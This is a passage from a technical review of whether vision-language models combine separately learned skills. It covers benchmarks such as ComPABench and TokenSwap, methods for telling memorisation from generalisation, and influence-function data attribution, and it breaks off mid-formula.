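The models were the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL. Each was trained on 4,000 examples of each separate task, then tested on 500 questions that combined the tasks. Some were trained with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions. Others were trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several solutions and training makes the ones that reach the right answer more likely.

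In the first experiment, the models trained only on text and were tested on pictures. After supervised fine-tuning, the 7B model answered 99.8% of the grid questions correctly in text but only 4.2% in pictures. It answered 16.2% of the area questions correctly in pictures. Reinforcement learning gave higher picture scores, with 5.2% on the grid questions and 28.0% on the area questions. These scores don't show whether the model failed to combine its skills or simply could not read the grid in the picture. The text training still helped the 3B model when it went on to reinforcement learning with pictures. It reached 64.4% on the grid task, compared with 49.6% without the text training.

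The second experiment kept to one modality and combined the two tasks. The accuracy on combined questions was:

| Training on the separate tasks | Text, 3B | Text, 7B | Pictures, 3B | Pictures, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 46.4% | 5.8% | 13.0% |
| Supervised | 0.6% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 7.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 93.0% | 81.2% | 17.4% | 31.2% |

Fine-tuning did not include the combined question, but the models could already answer almost half of the text versions beforehand. Reinforcement learning therefore made an existing ability more reliable. With pictures, the ability was weak before fine-tuning and stayed weak. Alibaba has not published Qwen2.5-VL's training data, which may include similar questions. Li and colleagues also trained every model on both tasks, so it is unclear how much training on areas alone would have helped.

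Failure to combine skills doesn't fully explain the harm done by supervised fine-tuning. When questions about pictures asked for the largest area instead of the total, which requires no second skill, the supervised 7B model got 1.4% right and the one trained with reinforcement learning got 95%. The supervised model had probably become tied to the exact questions in its training data, so it failed on combined questions because they were unfamiliar too.

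### Why practice might work where imitation fails

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce every word of the worked solution. A model trained on two kinds of solution learns to reproduce one or the other, and neither kind includes both finding the nearest shape and calculating its area. Reinforcement learning rewards the model mainly for its final answer, so the model can keep its own way of working through a problem.

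Li and colleagues used a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), with eight attempts per question. In its usual form, it compares the reward r of each attempt with those of the others:

advantage of an attempt = (r − average r) / standard deviation of r

Suppose two of the eight attempts are right and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to write the right attempts and less likely to write the wrong ones. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

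Training on separate skills can also improve a combined score just by making each step more reliable. If errors in the two steps are independent, raising the accuracy of each from 70% to 96% raises the combined score from 49% to 92%, even if the model has learned nothing new about combining them. But Qwen2.5-VL was already good at both text tasks, so this probably explains only part of its improvement.

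Studies of text-only models disagree about how much training on separate skills helps models combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had learned two mathematical skills through reinforcement learning, often reaching more than 69% accuracy on each, usually failed at problems that required both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise found little or no gain on chains of different skills. It identifies switching between skills as the main difficulty, because the model has to turn one skill's output into a suitable input for the next. ComPABench may be easier in this respect, since the model only has to carry over which shape is nearest.

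Results are better when training includes some combinations. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used functions that transform strings of text. Once a model knew the individual functions, reinforcement learning taught it to apply one to the output of another, including in new combinations and longer chains, but imitation training on the same data did not. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on two-part problems raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three-part problems from 46.4% to 73.7%. According to *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a model must have the separate skills first.

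Reinforcement learning may also help only if the model already combines the skills occasionally. In *Select and Improve* (2026), practice on problems with three to five parts brought no improvement unless the earlier supervised data had included some two-part problems. This may be because a model that solves a problem 1% of the time gets at least one of eight attempts right in only about 8% of cases (1 − 0.99⁸). A model that solves it 13% of the time does so in about 67% of cases, which gives it much more to learn from.

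Reinforcement learning can do more than select solutions the model already had. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* covers a small transformer whose pretraining data is fully known. After reinforcement learning, it solved held-out problems that it had rarely solved beforehand, even when given many more attempts.

### New combinations of medical images

Medical images are a useful test because each has an imaging type, a body part and a task, such as detecting cancer. Cai, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Compositional Generalization of Multimodal LLMs for Medical Imaging*, built a collection called Med-MAT by merging 106 datasets into 53 groups by these three properties. They held out one group at a time, trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on two others that together contained its properties, and tested it on the held-out group. For instance, the model might train on X-rays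 of bones and CT scans of brains, then be tested on X-rays of brains. The questions were multiple choice, with up to four options.

In that example, which was the best case, the model reached 91%, compared with 49% both before training and after training on the same amount of unrelated medical data. Cai and colleagues count 37 of 43 combinations as successes, but in more than half of the 43, the gain over unrelated training was 6 percentage points or less. Replacing the bone X-rays with lung X-rays gave a gain of 31 points in one test and none in another.

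The target groups were absent from fine-tuning. They were probably also rare in pretraining, since Cai and colleagues chose LLaVA for its minimal use of medical data, and its scores before fine-tuning were mostly close to chance. Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2 Vision, whose training data is undisclosed, each improved on seven of eight combinations.

The comparison with unrelated data does not show that the model combined anything. The unrelated data shared no property with the target, so a model trained only on CT scans of brains might also have beaten the model trained on unrelated data when tested on X-rays of brains. The two related groups also usually shared a property, often the task, with each other and the target, and this could help on its own.

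Another experiment comes closer to the missing control. For two targets, Cai and colleagues trained on all related groups except those that shared one property with the target, leaving out imaging type, body part and task in turn. They kept the amount of training data the same. Accuracy fell clearly each time, so each property seems to contribute. But leaving out every group with the same body part also removes the groups most like the target, including any that differ from it in only one property. A stricter test would compare training on the two groups at once with training on each group alone.

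In a follow-up benchmark, *CrossMed* (2025), models trained only to classify medical images improved by 7% at segmentation, which means marking the exact area of an organ or lesion.

The medical task is also less demanding than calculating areas, because a model can choose the right option by recognising a familiar sign of disease in an unfamiliar type of image. It does not have to use the result of one step in another, so success is closer to recognising new combinations of objects than to performing a new sequence of operations.

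### Training on the combinations themselves

A developer who doubts that separately trained skills will combine can add training examples that require several skills at once. Wu, Hwang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Visual Compositional Tuning* with a method called COMPACT. They listed ten basic visual skills, including counting, reading text and recognising colours, actions and spatial relationships. For each picture, they drew one to three skills at random and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash write questions that required all of them. "What color is the car?" requires recognising objects and colours. "What color is the object on the left side of the car?" also requires recognising spatial relationships.

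They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 32,000 of these questions and a random 5% of the 665,000 examples that normally make up its second training stage. Across eight benchmarks, its scores averaged 100.2% of what the model scored when trained on all 665,000. Training on a random selection of the same total size gave 95.4%.

Part of the gain came from the way Gemini writes questions. To measure this, Wu and colleagues had Gemini write questions that matched the usual LLaVA data in the number and type of skills. This comparison used only 16,000 new questions:

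| Training data (49,000 examples) | Average relative to full data |
|---|---|
| Random selection of the usual data | 96.3% |
| New questions, usual number of skills | 97.6% |
| New questions, more skills combined | 98.8% |

About half of the improvement therefore came from combining more skills. The differences are small, and individual benchmarks are noisy. On MM-Vet, for example, the model trained on a random tenth of the data scored 30.5, while the model trained on all of it scored 29.2.

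COMPACT does not test whether a model can perform a composed task it never trained on, because Wu and colleagues held out no combination of skills. That would require training a model on each skill separately and then asking it questions that need them together. They instead compared training on questions generated from one, two or three skills, and more skills led to higher scores on three benchmarks. Even questions generated from one skill often required others, since most questions about a picture involve recognising an object. Training on a mixture of all three kinds of question did better on average than training on three-skill questions alone, so the simpler questions still had some value.

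### In one pass or in writing

To give an area in a single pass through its layers, a generative VLM needs the measurements early in that pass, just as the model asked about the language of John Doe's city needed "Tokyo" early. If it first writes "base 6, height 4", those numbers become part of its input, and the rest is an ordinary text problem. Answering in a single pass and working through written steps are different abilities. The positive results on ComPABench concern written steps, since those models wrote out their reasoning, while the results on Med-MAT concern single-pass answers, since the medical models only had to choose an option.

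Ontalvilla, Ormazabal and Azkune (2025), in *Multimodal LLMs Do Not Compose Skills Optimally Across Modalities*, measured how much worse a model performs when it does a task all at once instead of in two steps. They either asked the model to solve the whole task in one call or called it twice, first to extract information from the picture and then to solve the problem using its own written result. The same model does both steps, so any difference in performance comes from how it uses its skills.

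One task was to add up the values of playing cards that met certain conditions. Llama 3.2 11B got 11.3% right when asked directly and 44.2% when the task was split into two calls. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, the figures were 99.4% and 99.6%. The direct prompts also asked the models to reason step by step, but this was not enough for Llama. Specifying which skills to use and in what order raised its score only to 13.1%.

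Fine-tuning Llama on the card sums brought it to 71.9% on that task. Fine-tuning it on a different card task, putting a new card in the right place in a sequence, left it at 14.4% on the sums. But training on the sums improved its card placement from 44.6% to 60.6%. Training on one composed task can therefore help with another, but not reliably.

Some models had much smaller gaps on questions shown as images of text. Ontalvilla and colleagues point out that one of them, Molmo, trained on data that included maths problems in images, and that Qwen2.5-VL trained on invoices, forms and receipts. These models may have learned the composed task directly.

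Models fail to combine skills in pictures partly because they write much shorter answers than they do for text. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave models school maths problems as text and as images of the same text. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 93.6% of the text versions, with answers averaging 617 characters, but only 30.7% of the image versions, with answers averaging 32. It reached 94.8% when it first transcribed the images and then solved the transcriptions in a second call, so it could read the images well enough.

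Sun and colleagues then trained the model on its own correct text solutions, each paired with an image of the problem, and left the vision encoder unchanged. Accuracy on images rose to 92.7%, but this training included the composed task. Another version used images from MMLU, a test of general and academic knowledge, and narrowed the gap on the maths problems from 62.9 to 8.6 points. MMLU includes some mathematics, so the composed task was not entirely new, but the model had apparently learned a general habit of working through problems shown as images.

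ComPABench shows that writing more is not always enough. Li and colleagues tried two additions to reinforcement learning with pictures. One made the model describe the picture before reasoning about it. The other rewarded correct intermediate results, such as the area of a single shape. The last column of this table is the accuracy one would expect on combined questions if the two separate skills failed independently:

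| Training of the 7B model | Areas | Grid | Combined | Areas × grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 74.6% | 83.2% | 31.2% | 62% |
| With descriptions | 87.4% | 84.6% | 28.0% | 74% |
| With intermediate rewards | 76.0% | 85.8% | 39.6% | 65% |
| With both | 73.8% | 88.4% | 52.8% | 65% |

Descriptions alone made the model better at both separate tasks but slightly worse at the combined one. With both additions, the combined score came much closer to the score predicted from the separate skills. That prediction is rough, because the combined pictures contain both measurements and a grid and can be larger than those in training. Still, the plain model's shortfall of about 30 points suggests that it had trouble with more than the separate steps. The remedy also requires checking intermediate results, which is easy for computer-drawn shapes and much harder for ordinary photographs.

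### Has the gap narrowed?

*TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It replaced some of the words in multiple-choice questions from MMLU with pictures of the things they named, so that a model had to recognise the things and then reason about them. All 42 models did worse with the pictures. The loss averaged 25.5 percentage points for ordinary models and 10.1 for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Gemini 3 Flash lost the least, at 4.2 points, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 5.7. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not reliably reduce the loss, so the advantage of reasoning models probably comes from their training.

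Most of this loss comes from difficulty recognising what the photograph-like pictures showed, not from a failure to combine skills. When Hua and colleagues replaced the words with images of the same words, the loss was much smaller. The exact figures depend on how they selected the questions, because they kept only those that Gemini 2.0 Flash answered correctly in text. When they used GPT-5 mini instead, the loss rose to 7.7 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 8.1 for Claude Opus 4.6, but the ranking of the models they compared did not change.

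At least one commercial system no longer does worse when problems are shown as images of text. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.2 solved 96.5% of the school maths problems from images and 95.8% from text. OpenAI has probably trained it on many problems of this kind, so the result is weak evidence about tasks that are missing from training. Both studies cover models only up to early 2026.

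Models still often fail at a composed task when researchers control the training and leave that task out. In *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (2026), Qwen3-8B learned to turn a line of chess notation into a text diagram, to reason about such diagrams, and to turn them back into notation, but it scored close to zero when it had to do all three in sequence. Models that control robots from images and instructions can also struggle with new combinations of skills they have learned, according to *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026).

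*Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for models that process sound as well as images and text. Extra training in reasoning with text alone improved how well these models reasoned about sound and images together. It worked better than a full programme of audio-visual training and took less computing power. The models could already perceive sounds and images, and some had probably learned to reason about them too. By contrast, Qwen2.5-VL had almost no ability to solve grid problems from pictures before it was trained on them in text.

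## How can one show that a correct answer was not memorised?

A model may answer correctly because it memorised the answer rather than because it combined training examples. To address this, researchers can measure how much the answer depends on particular training examples, or design the experiment so that no single memorised example would be enough to produce it.

### Measuring dependence on single examples

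*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) defined the counterfactual test of memorisation, which Feldman and Zhang later applied to ImageNet. The test scores each training example by how much more often a model predicts its label correctly when trained with the example than without it. Feldman counts a label as memorised if its score exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5. The average score over a training set equals the expected gap between accuracy on training examples and accuracy on new ones, so a classifier that gets 100% of its training images and 80% of new images right has an average score of about 0.2.

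Neural networks can learn over 90% of the labels in ImageNet even when the labels are random, which they can only do by memorising them, since random labels have no relation to the images. High accuracy on the training data is therefore no evidence that a model has learned a rule.

Feldman also explains why accurate models have to memorise rare examples, such as the only photograph of an unusual kind of chair. One photograph doesn't show whether similar ones will appear later, but memorising its label improves accuracy if they do and has almost no effect on accuracy if they don't. In one numerical example, a dataset has 50,000 examples of up to 50,000 kinds, and the frequency of the i-th most common kind is proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their kind, and a learner that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible.

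Applying the definition literally to ImageNet would require retraining a network more than a million times, once for each photograph. Feldman and Zhang avoided this by training their 2,000 networks on random subsets. Every photograph was in some subsets and missing from others, so they could use the same networks to compare training with and without each photograph.

A contrastive model such as CLIP gives no label that could be right or wrong. In *Captured by Captions*, Wang and colleagues therefore compare similarities. Their measure, CLIPMem, uses a model f trained with the pair of image I and caption T, and a model g trained without it:

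a(f) = s(I, T) − average of s(I, t) − average of s(i, T)

CLIPMem(I, T) = a(f) − a(g)

Here s is the cosine similarity between an image's vector and a caption's, and the averages cover captions t and images i that neither model trained on. The value of a is high only if the model places I and T close to each other and far from the other images and captions. With invented numbers, if a is 0.80 − 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.60 for f and 0.45 − 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.20 for g, the pair would score 0.40. For a plain photograph of a dog with the caption "a dog", a would be high in both models, so the pair would score close to zero.

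Wang and colleagues trained two models, f and g, on mostly the same part of COCO, but gave each some image-caption pairs that the other lacked. They then scored 5,000 pairs that only f had trained on for memorisation. Because g lacked all 5,000, a pair's score can partly reflect the absence of similar pairs from g's training data. When they shuffled the captions of 500 of these pairs, those pairs scored 0.586 on average and the others 0.440. In the unaltered data, pairs with wrong or imprecise captions scored highest, followed by pairs with unusual images.

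They also conclude that CLIP's text encoder memorises more than its image encoder, with scores of 0.209 and 0.168 on a measure for single encoders. The evidence for this is weaker. The measure compares different versions of the same item. For images these are crops, but for texts they are separately written captions, so the two scores may not be comparable. Another passage of the paper gives 0.209 as the image encoder's score. Training with five captions per image lowered CLIPMem from 0.438 to 0.423. Training with five generated images per caption lowered it almost as much, to 0.424, although that run also left out 6,000 badly matched pairs.

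Removing up to 100 of the most memorised pairs from COCO and retraining CLIP made it more accurate on ImageNet than removing random pairs did. Somewhere between 400 and 800 removed pairs, this reversed, and removing the most memorised pairs made CLIP less accurate than removing random ones. Wang and colleagues argue that the most memorised pairs have wrong captions, which harm the model, while the next most memorised are correct but unusual pairs that the model needs.

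An older measure for contrastive models tests whether they have stored details that captions leave out. In *Déjà vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models*, Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri (2024) extended the déjà vu test for image encoders to CLIP. They trained two models on separate sets of image-caption pairs. They then took a caption from one model's training set, had both models find the pictures in a public collection that most closely matched it, and checked how many objects from the caption's original photograph appeared in them. Suppose the caption is "breakfast at home" and the photograph also shows a parrot. If only the model trained on this pair retrieves pictures of parrots, it has probably stored a detail that the caption doesn't mention.

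With 10 million training pairs, the model that had trained on a pair recovered more of its objects than the other model on a net 9.2% of pairs (the share where it recovered more minus the share where it recovered fewer). Hiding 30% of caption words during training cut this to 3.8%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 25.2% to 24.1%. Memorisation also decreased as the training set grew. The test requires two specially trained models, so it could not be applied to a model that someone else had already trained. Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues later found simpler ways to estimate what a model could infer from general associations without retraining. In their tests, open models typically memorised less overall than similar models trained on a subset of the data.

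### Controls for an experiment on combination

All these scores describe examples in the training data. Experiments on combination need other controls because their test questions were not in that data.

Invented labels, such as the codes for photographs or "City 50337", ensure that the model didn't learn the answer in its original training, before it saw the new examples. The model could still have memorised the answer from the new examples, because it can learn to link a code to a single image crop.

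For familiar things, researchers have to search the training data for the combination, or they may call it new when the model has seen it often. The search should cover both captions and pictures. Even then it can miss a few items, as Gideoni and colleagues' early filter missed some toothbrushes, or count a common combination as new, as in the retrieval tests with CLIP.

Searching for exact matches misses resized copies, reworded captions and other photographs from the same series, so a researcher might mistake recall of a near-copy for an answer to something new. Leave-one-out scores don't help identify near-copies either, because near-copies score close to zero, like the crops of one cat.

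Near-duplicates in the training set can make a test for copying miss a copy. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart, 2025) uses a common test for image generators. It divides the distance between a generated image and its nearest training image by the distance to the second nearest, and counts the image as a copy if the ratio is below 1/3. With distances of 2 and 10, the ratio is 0.2 and the image counts as a copy. But if the training set contains two versions of the same picture, at distances of 2 and 2.1, the ratio is 0.95 and the test misses the copy. It is therefore safer to remove near-duplicates before training.

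Training a baseline without one of the parts shows whether the other part was enough on its own. The experiment with medical images lacked this control, while Zhou and colleagues came close to it when they removed the clear crops. Even a model that beats both single-part baselines may not have combined the parts. Suppose accuracy is 25% without either part, 45% with only the first, 40% with only the second, and 60% with both. The separate gains of 20 and 15 points add up to the full 35-point gain, so each part may have helped with different questions. An accuracy of 90% with both would be much harder to explain this way. The amount of training should also be the same in every run.

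The experiment with ambiguous crops had no control with shuffled labels. Shuffling breaks the link between examples but leaves the pictures, the set of labels and the amount of training unchanged. This control prevents a researcher from attributing the effects of practice to that link.

### New pictures made of old pieces

Even a perfect search for copies shows only that the whole is new. Image generators can produce new pictures from stored parts, as Kamb and Ganguli (2024) explain in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*. A diffusion model trains by removing noise from pictures. To generate an image, it starts with pure noise and removes it step by step. The puzzle is that a perfect solution to the training task could only reproduce training images. Leaving aside a rescaling of the images, each step would move the picture towards a weighted average of them,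 with weights

wᵢ ∝ exp(−dᵢ²/2σ²)

where dᵢ is the distance from the picture to training image i, and σ is the remaining noise. Suppose d² is 1 for one training image and 2 for another. At σ² = 1, the nearer image has about 1.6 times the weight of the other. At σ² = 0.05, it has about 22,000 times the weight, so the picture turns into a copy of it.

Kamb and Ganguli argue that convolutional networks, which process images through small filters, avoid copying whole training images because of two limitations. Each pixel changes based only on its surroundings, and the filters are the same everywhere, so the network has little information about the pixel's position. The weights given to training images then apply to small pieces instead of whole images, so different parts of the picture can move towards pieces of different training images and form a mosaic.

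Their simplest example has only two training images, one all black and one all white. If each pixel depends on the 3 × 3 square around it, the model can generate any black-and-white picture in which every pixel has the majority colour of its square. It can therefore generate stripes two pixels wide, which appear in neither training image, because each pixel's square contains six pixels of its own colour and three of the other.

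The theory also predicts what real networks generate from a given starting noise. For one type of convolutional network, the median r² between prediction and result was 0.90 to 0.96 on four sets of small images, where 1 is a perfect match. The theory also reproduces errors such as trousers with three legs. In the last steps, each pixel depends on an area less than about five pixels wide, so part of the picture can become a leg regardless of how many legs there already are.

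The match was weaker, at 0.77, for a network with attention layers, which connect distant parts of a picture. A prediction that only reproduces training images scored 0.48 on the same pictures. The network often seemed to turn the predicted mosaic into a more coherent object, which the theory doesn't explain. Many larger generators also have attention layers, so mosaics are probably only part of how they work.

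A mosaic combines training examples, but it is close to look-up repeated many times and requires no representation of trousers as a thing with two legs. A VLM that recognises a whole photograph from stored crops could work similarly.

### Generalisation before copying

Whether a generator copies whole images also depends on how long it trains. Favero and colleagues trained diffusion models with about 500 million parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 small photographs. At first the models improved on both training images and new ones. Later they improved only on the training images and began to copy them. By the end of training, 1% of the images from the model with the largest training set were copies, compared with 100% from the models with smaller sets. The training time before copying began was roughly proportional to the number of training images.

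Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, found the same order with photographs of faces. For one size of network and n training images, their results were approximately:

steps until the pictures are good ≈ 100,000

steps until copying begins ≈ 300 × n

With 1,000 images, copying would begin after about 300,000 steps, and with 10,000 after about 3 million. The larger set still delayed copying when every step used all the images, so the delay can't be due to each image coming up less often.

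In another experiment, Favero and colleagues trained two models on separate sets of 2,048 celebrity photographs and had both generate faces from the same noise. Before the models began copying their training photographs, they produced almost identical faces. These faces can't depend on any particular photograph, because the two sets had none in common. With more training, each model's pictures became more like its own training set. This comparison replaces the whole training set at once, so it avoids the problem that leave-one-out scores have with near-duplicates within a set.

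Larger models start copying sooner. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026), the largest network had memorised more than 95% of its training examples within 4,000 passes, while the smallest had memorised barely 10% after 100,000. According to *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026), copying is rare in practice because, with large datasets, it would take more training than is feasible. But models can also memorise without copying. *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) reports that leading diffusion models remove noise better from their training images than from new ones, and that this gap grows with longer training.

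In contrastive models, generalisation less clearly comes before memorisation. In Jayaraman and colleagues' experiments, CLIP's accuracy and memorisation both rose with more training. Stopping after 20 passes through the training data instead of 200 reduced memorisation without eliminating it, and lowered accuracy. An experiment that tests whether a model can combine training examples should therefore measure it at several points in training, since one score can't show whether the model generalised before it memorised or the two developed together.

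### When expectation overrides the image

A VLM can also answer from memory when it is given a picture. If it says that a dog in a photograph has four legs, it may have counted them or only recognised a dog. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, separated these possibilities by using an image generator to add a leg to pictures of 91 animals. Five leading models of the time answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly, but counted the legs correctly in only 2.1% of cases when the pictures were altered. Across seven types of picture, including logos, flags and chessboards, 75.7% of the answers matched what would normally be true.

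The image encoders apparently weren't the problem, because a linear probe could recover the number of legs from VLM encoders' vectors with 95.3% accuracy. The expectations behind the errors can also come from the picture itself rather than from training. Vo and colleagues drew new grids of dots or tally marks in which one cell broke the pattern. The models counted that cell's contents correctly only 22.4% of the time, and over half of their errors followed the pattern of the surrounding cells.

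The problem persisted in GPT-5. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), it answered 93.2% of counting questions correctly on original images but only 15.1% on altered ones, where 84.5% of its answers matched the number one would normally expect. More recent models do considerably better. *SABRE* (August 2026) reports 60.3% for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash on Vo and colleagues' benchmark, compared with 20.3% for the best 2025 model on the counting questions. The newer figure may also include yes-or-no questions, which would make the comparison inexact. But none of the five original models exceeded 30% on those either, so most of the improvement is probably real.

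Vo and colleagues found that putting examples of altered animals in the prompt didn't help. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had more success in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, using open models and a balanced mix of ordinary and altered pictures. Sixteen examples raised the largest Qwen3-VL's accuracy by 27.2 percentage points on altered pictures but only 2.9 on ordinary ones. Across five model families, the gain on both kinds of picture together ranged from 9.7 to 30.3 points. The smallest models gained less, and shuffling the answers in the examples had little effect on them, so they probably made little use of what the examples showed.

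The examples seem to bring out an ability the model already had. Without any examples, Gemma 4 31B counted legs correctly 40.9% of the time. Blocking the parts of its image input that indicated the kind of animal raised accuracy to 58.8%, and blocking the same number of random parts helped less. Examples didn't reliably improve the counting of 8 to 16 plain shapes, where there was no misleading expectation to overcome.

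Examples in the prompt may also replace one expectation with another. When given sixteen examples, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL gained 32.6 points on counting the legs of altered animals but lost 7 points on ordinary ones. Wang, Wu and colleagues attribute the loss to unreliable counting, but examples of three-legged birds and five-legged dogs could also have made the model more likely to give unusual answers.

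A five-legged dog is a new combination of familiar parts, so these results also matter for tests of composition. A model may detect the fifth leg but still answer "four" because it expects dogs to have four legs, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that it can't represent the combination. The same expectation could let it answer correctly about an ordinary dog without counting the legs.

### Which step each test can establish

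Each type of test can provide evidence for a different step of the ladder from look-up through linking to composition:

| Result | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One example has a high memorisation score | Dependence on a stored example, as in look-up | Whether the model also generalises from it |
| A generated picture has no close copy in the training data | Only that the whole is new | Whether it is a mosaic of stored pieces |
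| The model answers correctly about an altered familiar object | Use of the image instead of the usual expectation | Whether training included similar altered pictures |
| The model connects parts through an invented label, but not if one part is missing or the labels are shuffled | Linking | Whether the ability extends to things that share no label |
| The model handles many held-out combinations, including when the wrong options swap their parts | Composition, if near-copies are also absent from training | Whether it extends to other kinds of parts |

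To show composition, a model must also score higher than it could through partial look-up. On the grid of four colours and four shapes, copying labels already gives 50%, so a score of 60% would be weak evidence. A better measure counts an answer as correct only if both labels are right, because a model that always copies a trained combination would then score zero on the held-out ones.

Most of these controls require access to the training data or the ability to retrain the model, and outside researchers usually have neither for a commercial VLM. They can still test it on newly invented material, such as the patterned grids, but they usually can't find out which similar examples it learned from.

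## Can one predict from the data what a model will learn?

Unlike most outside researchers, a developer can look through a VLM's training data before training begins. Three predictions would be useful: how accurately the model will handle new combinations of familiar parts, whether it will learn a fact or link that no single example states, and what it will fail to learn if the developer removes some of the data. Accuracy on familiar kinds of combination is the easiest to predict. Removing a whole subject also has fairly predictable effects, at least in language models. There seems to be no reliable way to tell from the data alone whether a model will infer an unstated fact.

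### Accuracy on new combinations

The frequency of single objects and the PMI of pairs both predict CLIP's average accuracy. Wiedemer and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a curve that gives the probability of a correct retrieval for each mean frequency. They fitted it to models they had already trained and tested, so a developer would have to use the curve of a similar model to make predictions for a new one. This is reasonable because the pattern was much the same across designs and sizes.

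Wiedemer and colleagues expect prediction to be harder when a model has to match each attribute to the right one of several objects, which is the binding problem. One cannot tell from how often the parts appear in the training data whether a model will solve it.

Measurements of the model itself can also help. Encoders with more additive vectors tend to do better on new combinations. Gideoni and colleagues trained 37 versions of LLaVA that differed only in how their image encoders had been pretrained. They measured how often two items that the image encoder places close together are also close together in the language model. Versions with more agreement tended to do better on four tests that VLMs often fail, including Winoground and counting the legs on altered animals. The correlation was close to zero on two tests that mainly require reasoning. A developer could therefore compare encoders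 before building the VLM, although the correlation doesn't prove that better agreement causes better scores.

### Whether a model will learn an unstated fact

A developer can check whether the data contain enough information to determine a fact. If they don't, a model can only guess. Distances to three known cities are enough to locate a fourth. Similarly, if the vectors for colours and shapes are additive, the colour-shape pairs in the data determine the missing pairs, as long as shared colours or shapes link them all together.

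But the same information can be enough for one training run and not for another, and a list of the training examples would not show the difference. GPT-3.5 identified Paris from its distances to other cities but mistook Ankara for Istanbul. Qwen2-VL connected codes with names at one learning rate and failed at lower ones. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, reordering the same sentences changed what a model could infer from them.

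The best predictor so far is the accuracy of a linear probe, which correlated closely with how far a new label spread in Mehri and Schütze's experiments with relabelled facts. A developer can use it before fine-tuning an existing model, but not before training one from scratch, because there is no model to probe yet. The correlation also only ranks relations within a model, so it doesn't give a probe accuracy above which a model is sure to make the inference.

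### Scoring single examples

Data attribution works in the opposite direction. It starts from a trained model's output and estimates how much each training example contributed to it. Influence functions make this estimate without the repeated retraining that the counterfactual test of memorisation requires:

change in test loss if example i is removed ≈ (1/N) × g_test · H⁻¹ · g_i

N is the number of training examples. The gradient g_i measures how the loss on example i changes as the weights change, and g_test measures the same for the test question. H measures how sharply the average training loss curves around the trained weights. H⁻¹ · g_i, divided by N, estimates how far the weights would move without example i, and multiplying by g_test converts this into a change in the test loss. For a model with a single weight, 100 examples, g_i = 2, H = 4 and g_test = 3, removing the example would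 raise the test loss by about (1/100) × 3 × (1/4) × 2 = 0.015, so the example was helping slightly.

The usual estimate for a group is the sum of its members' scores. This can fail badly when the members can replace each other. Suppose a photograph's 64 crops all carry the same code, and each crop has an independent 20% chance of being enough for the model to learn the link between photograph and code. With k crops in training, the probability that the model learns the link is 1 − 0.8ᵏ:

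| Crops in training | Probability of learning the link |
|---|---|
| 64 | 99.99994% |
| 63 | 99.99992% |
| 32 | 99.92% |
| 16 | 97.2% |
| 4 | 59.0% |
| 0 | 0% |

Removing any one of the 64 crops changes practically nothing, but removing all of them lowers the probability from almost 100% to zero. Adding up the 64 single scores predicts a drop of only about 0.001 percentage points. Influence functions have this problem because they extend the slope at the current model in a straight line, and with 64 crops the curve is almost flat.

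Averaging over many random training sets, as Feldman and Zhang did for ImageNet, doesn't solve the problem here. A random half of the data would still contain about 32 crops, so losing one more would rarely matter. The average effects of the 64 crops add up to less than 2 percentage points. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (2022) proves that the average effect of deleting a group equals the sum of its members' individual effects plus a residual. For the crops, the residual accounts for nearly all of the group's effect.

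### Scoring groups

The sum often works better than this example suggests. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) trained logistic regression, a simple classifier, on five datasets. For each dataset they formed 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the data. Most groups were made up of similar or influential examples. They then compared each group's summed scores with the effect of retraining without that group.

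The summed scores and the true effects ranked the groups in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99. But the sums were usually too small, so they were better for finding the most important groups than for measuring their effects. Koh and colleagues also constructed counterexamples, which show that the two rankings need not agree on other datasets.

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, made the test harder by choosing groups of very similar examples and including small neural networks. In the hardest cases, the rank correlation between summed scores and retraining fell to near zero. Their remedy adds a term for every pair of examples in the group. With u_i = H⁻¹ · g_i for each example and u_S for the sum over the group, the estimate becomes

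(1/N) × g_test · u_S + (1/2N²) × u_S · H_test · u_S

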